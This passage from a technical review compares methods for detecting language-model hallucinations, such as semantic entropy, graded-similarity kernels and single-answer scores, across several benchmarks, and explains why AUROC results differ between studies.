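Marking several answers per question also limits any question-level score. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of 100 questions. For each of those, beam search returns one right answer and three wrong alternatives, and for each of the others it returns four wrong answers. A score that perfectly separates the questions that the model knows from those it doesn't know would have an AUROC of 1 with one low-temperature answer per question. With all 400 answers marked, its AUROC would be 0.79. Three sevenths of the wrong answers belong to known questions, where they get the same score as the right ones. (Qiu and Miikkulainen also ran a test with at most one answer per question at a time, and SD still did better than SE.)

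Errors in the labels have a smaller effect. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a random fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\epsilon)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

If one label in ten were wrong, roughly the error rate of the judge Nikitin and colleagues used, a true AUROC of 0.86 would appear as 0.79. The effect of mistakes by the ROUGE-L rule is harder to predict because those mistakes depend on shared words and so aren't random.

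Model size explains little of the difference in scores. Ou and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.81 for SE on TriviaQA with a 3-billion-parameter model, higher than the 0.77 for Llama 2 70B Chat in the KLE paper. The most likely reasons for the low scores in the semantic density paper are beam search and marking several answers, which also fit SD's loss of its lead over SE in the tests by Ou and colleagues.

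### Graded scores in a common benchmark

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark that gives every detector the same answers and labels. It also lists the settings in which each detector was originally tested, few of which match. For example, SE was originally tested on LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters, and EigenScore on OPT and LLaMA models with at most 13 billion.

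OpenHalDet covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, including summaries, worked solutions to math problems, and computer code. The main tests use two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with five samples per question. KLE, semantic density and SNNE are not among the detectors. But the benchmark does include lexical similarity, the mean word overlap between the samples, which is what SNNE becomes at a large scale $\tau$. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

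| Score | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

On question answering, the graded question-level scores detect errors about as well as semantic entropy. Their advantage is large only on math, where the models write out their reasoning step by step. Two worked solutions rarely entail each other, even if they reach the same number, so most samples probably end up in separate clusters. Comparing only the final numbers might remove much of the advantage, since on short arithmetic answers the share of samples that agree with the majority did as well as the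 best embedding score.

SelfCheckGPT compares the displayed answer with the other samples, so it scores that particular answer. It beats SE on every task except code. Perplexity needs no extra samples and does best of the five on question answering. So for question answering, scoring the displayed answer mattered more than grading the similarities.

None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the benchmark's main table is below 0.50, although many detectors are close to chance and should sometimes fall below it. Li and colleagues may have reversed the direction of scores that ranked the answers backwards, which would make weak detectors look better than they are. Five of the Qwen3 entries for perplexity match those of another likelihood score to two decimals, so the table may contain copying errors. The benchmark also samples only five answers per question, which puts SE at a disadvantage, as it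 did in the tests of SEU.

### Clusters and kernels on the same embeddings

The comparisons above change both the judge and the formula, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026) includes an experiment that keeps the judge fixed. For each question, it samples ten answers, embeds them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and computes the cosine similarity between each pair. DSE is computed by clustering answers whose cosine exceeds a cutoff, and the von Neumann entropy is computed from the same cosines without a cutoff. The cutoff was tuned for each dataset on separate labeled questions, which favors DSE because the von Neumann entropy needs no labels.

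The models are also larger and newer than in most other tests: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Averaging the AUROCs over the four models gives the following table. It also includes the sequence-probability version of CoCoA, which multiplies the uncertainty of the displayed answer by its dissimilarity to the samples:

| Dataset | DSE | Von Neumann entropy | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
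| Finance and law facts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The von Neumann entropy beats DSE in 17 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, counting a set of 30 questions about long documents. It does better in all six combinations with GPT-5.4 but in only two of five with Llama. Each dataset has at most 200 questions, so each AUROC has a 95% interval of about ±0.1, and single comparisons mean little. Overall, the results favor the graded score, but its average lead on the first four datasets is only 0.04, and most of its AUROCs are too low for it to be useful alone.

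CoCoA leads on every dataset in the table except the summaries. On the other four, it beats the von Neumann entropy by 0.05 on average. It uses token probabilities as well as graded similarity, so these results don't show which of the two helps more. But they are consistent with OpenHalDet's finding that scores for the displayed answer do better than scores for the question.

The experiment also included the epistemic term from Walha and colleagues' spectral split. Its AUROC was always within about 0.02 of DSE's. The original split needs answers to several clarifications of each question, but these samples all answer a single version, so the term probably can't measure what it was designed to measure here.

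### Ties that a graded score can break

The financial summaries are an extreme case. For 99% of the questions that produced a hallucinated summary, all ten samples fell into one cluster. DSE was therefore 0 for practically every question, whether the summary was right or wrong, and its AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for every model. Sentence-length answers tend to have the opposite problem under a strict entailment test, because every sample gets its own cluster. In both cases the scores tie, and AUROC counts each tie as half a win, which pulls it toward 0.5.

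A graded score can break such a tie only if the sampled answers differ in their text. Suppose 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come from questions with a DSE of $\log 10$. Then 64% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied and contribute 0.32 to the AUROC. Breaking all those ties correctly would add another 0.32. If the 80% instead come from questions where all ten samples are the same word, every similarity is 1 and no kernel can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

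This largely explains where graded similarity helps. It helps most with one-sentence answers that fall into many clusters. SNNE's PRR was nearly double DSE's on one-sentence summaries but only slightly higher on short answers to questions. There is no gain for numerical answers, since two numbers are either equal or not.

However, breaking ties helps only if the remaining differences are related to errors. On the financial summaries, the von Neumann entropy had an AUROC of 0.31 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.72 with GPT-5.4, using the same prompts and encoder. With Llama, correct summaries usually had more varied samples than incorrect ones. It isn't clear why the direction differs, but without labeled examples, someone using the score wouldn't know which direction applied.

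Both the clusters and the kernel scored close to chance on the finance and law questions. Many of the answers are exact dates, names and amounts. One hallucinated answer differed from the correct "December 15, 2022" only in the year. Embeddings of two such dates are very similar, so both methods can miss the disagreement.

### Errors that every sample repeats

All measures of spread rely on the assumption that a model's wrong answers vary. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured how often this assumption fails. They sampled three answers to each question from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA (questions about facts of varying popularity). A question counts as an error if none of the three contains the right answer. They call the error "Ghost" if at least two of the answers agree and "Flickering" if all three differ. In one Ghost error, a model asked which sport Masahito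 Noto plays said baseball three times, but he plays football. In a Flickering error, it gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed *The Mission*.

The tests covered two standard language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps. The share of Ghost errors was 59% to 77% for the standard models and 16% to 77% for the diffusion models. These shares depend heavily on how agreement between answers is judged. They are based on word overlap between extracted answers, and with two-way entailment instead, the range over all four models fell to 7% to 56%.

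They then measured how well different scores separate each kind of error from the questions that the model got right. One score is the disagreement between the extracted answers, where two answers either match or don't. The other is the average cosine distance between embeddings of the full responses, which is the same as SEU. For a mixture of two kinds of errors, the overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is. The last two columns use this to compute the AUROC over all errors:

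| | Ghost share | Ghost, match | Ghost, SEU | Flickering, match | Flickering, SEU | All errors, match | All errors, SEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 77% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 60% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 59% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 67% | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
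| Llama, HotpotQA | 63% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, PopQA | 65% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Matching answers detects Flickering errors very well but Ghost errors only about as well as chance. Darshan and colleagues warn that this gap is partly circular, because agreement between the answers defines the two kinds of error and is also the score. SEU doesn't reuse the matching step, but it also detects Ghost errors less well than Flickering ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

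SEU is better than matching on Ghost errors and worse on Flickering ones. Because Ghost errors are more common in these models, SEU is slightly better overall. This modestly supports graded similarity, and the advantage plausibly arises because two responses can give the same short answer but differ in the rest of the sentence. However, matching used only the extracted answers while SEU used the full responses, so some of the difference may come from the extra text. With three samples, a matching score can also take very few values.

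If Ghost errors look exactly like right answers, they also limit the best possible AUROC. When a share $g$ of the errors are Ghost errors, even perfect detection of the Flickering errors gives an AUROC of only $1-g/2$. At $g = 60\%$, the limit is 0.70 for any formula.

The definition of a right answer makes the scores look slightly worse than they are. A question counts as right if at least one of the three samples contains the correct answer, so if the answer is Paris, one "Paris" and two "Oslo" count as right. The samples for such a question disagree a lot, but the question belongs to the group that should have little disagreement. This may be why matching has an AUROC of only 0.40 on Llama's Ghost errors in HotpotQA. The Ghost group also includes some non-answers. For example, Llama said three times that it couldn't determine the religion of St George's Cathedral because there are several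 cathedrals with that name, which is a cautious answer rather than a confident error.

Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream got 347 of the same questions wrong. Of these, 181 were Ghost errors for LLaDA and Flickering for Dream, and only 17 were the reverse. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Comparing samples from two models could therefore expose some errors that one model repeats. This evidence comes from two diffusion models and may not carry over to standard language models, which often learn from similar texts.

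A detector can also use signals from within a single answer. For the diffusion models, Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on when each word of the answer became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. It detected Ghost errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, although it did worse on them than on Flickering errors.

### Questions with many right answers

The opposite failure occurs when answers vary and are all correct. McCabe and colleagues cite Ilia and Aziz's 2024 paper, *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, for the point that diverse answers don't have to be wrong. McCabe and colleagues' own POTATO questions include "Name a continent on Earth," which has seven right answers, and a request to name a piece by Beethoven, which has 722. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the seven continents has a semantic entropy of $\log 7$, or 1.95, which is higher than the 0.69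 of a model that splits its answers evenly between the right city and a wrong one.

Graded similarity helps with such questions only if the judge correctly labels the answers as compatible. If the NLI model labels every pair as contradictory, KLE reaches its maximum. Even if it labels every pair as neutral, KLE for ten answers is 1.30 at the default scale, close to the 1.37 for an even split between two contradictory answers. Semantic density has the same problem, because each right answer gets little support from the others.

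Real models don't necessarily give hundreds of different answers to a question that has hundreds of right ones. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each POTATO question 100 times and sorted the answers by hand. The number of different answers it gave correlated only weakly with the number of possible right answers.

AmbigQA also shows that spread can be useful even when a question has many right answers. One of its questions asks how many jury members there are in a criminal trial, and *From Tokens to Semantics* notes that 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Yet DSE did best on AmbigQA in that experiment, with an average AUROC of 0.62. The samples for wrong answers fell into a single cluster less often there than on any other dataset, so DSE had more variation to measure.

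The harm is greater when a system applies a fixed threshold to a mix of questions. A threshold tuned on trivia questions with one right answer each would reject most of the correct replies to "Name a continent on Earth" if the model varied its choice.
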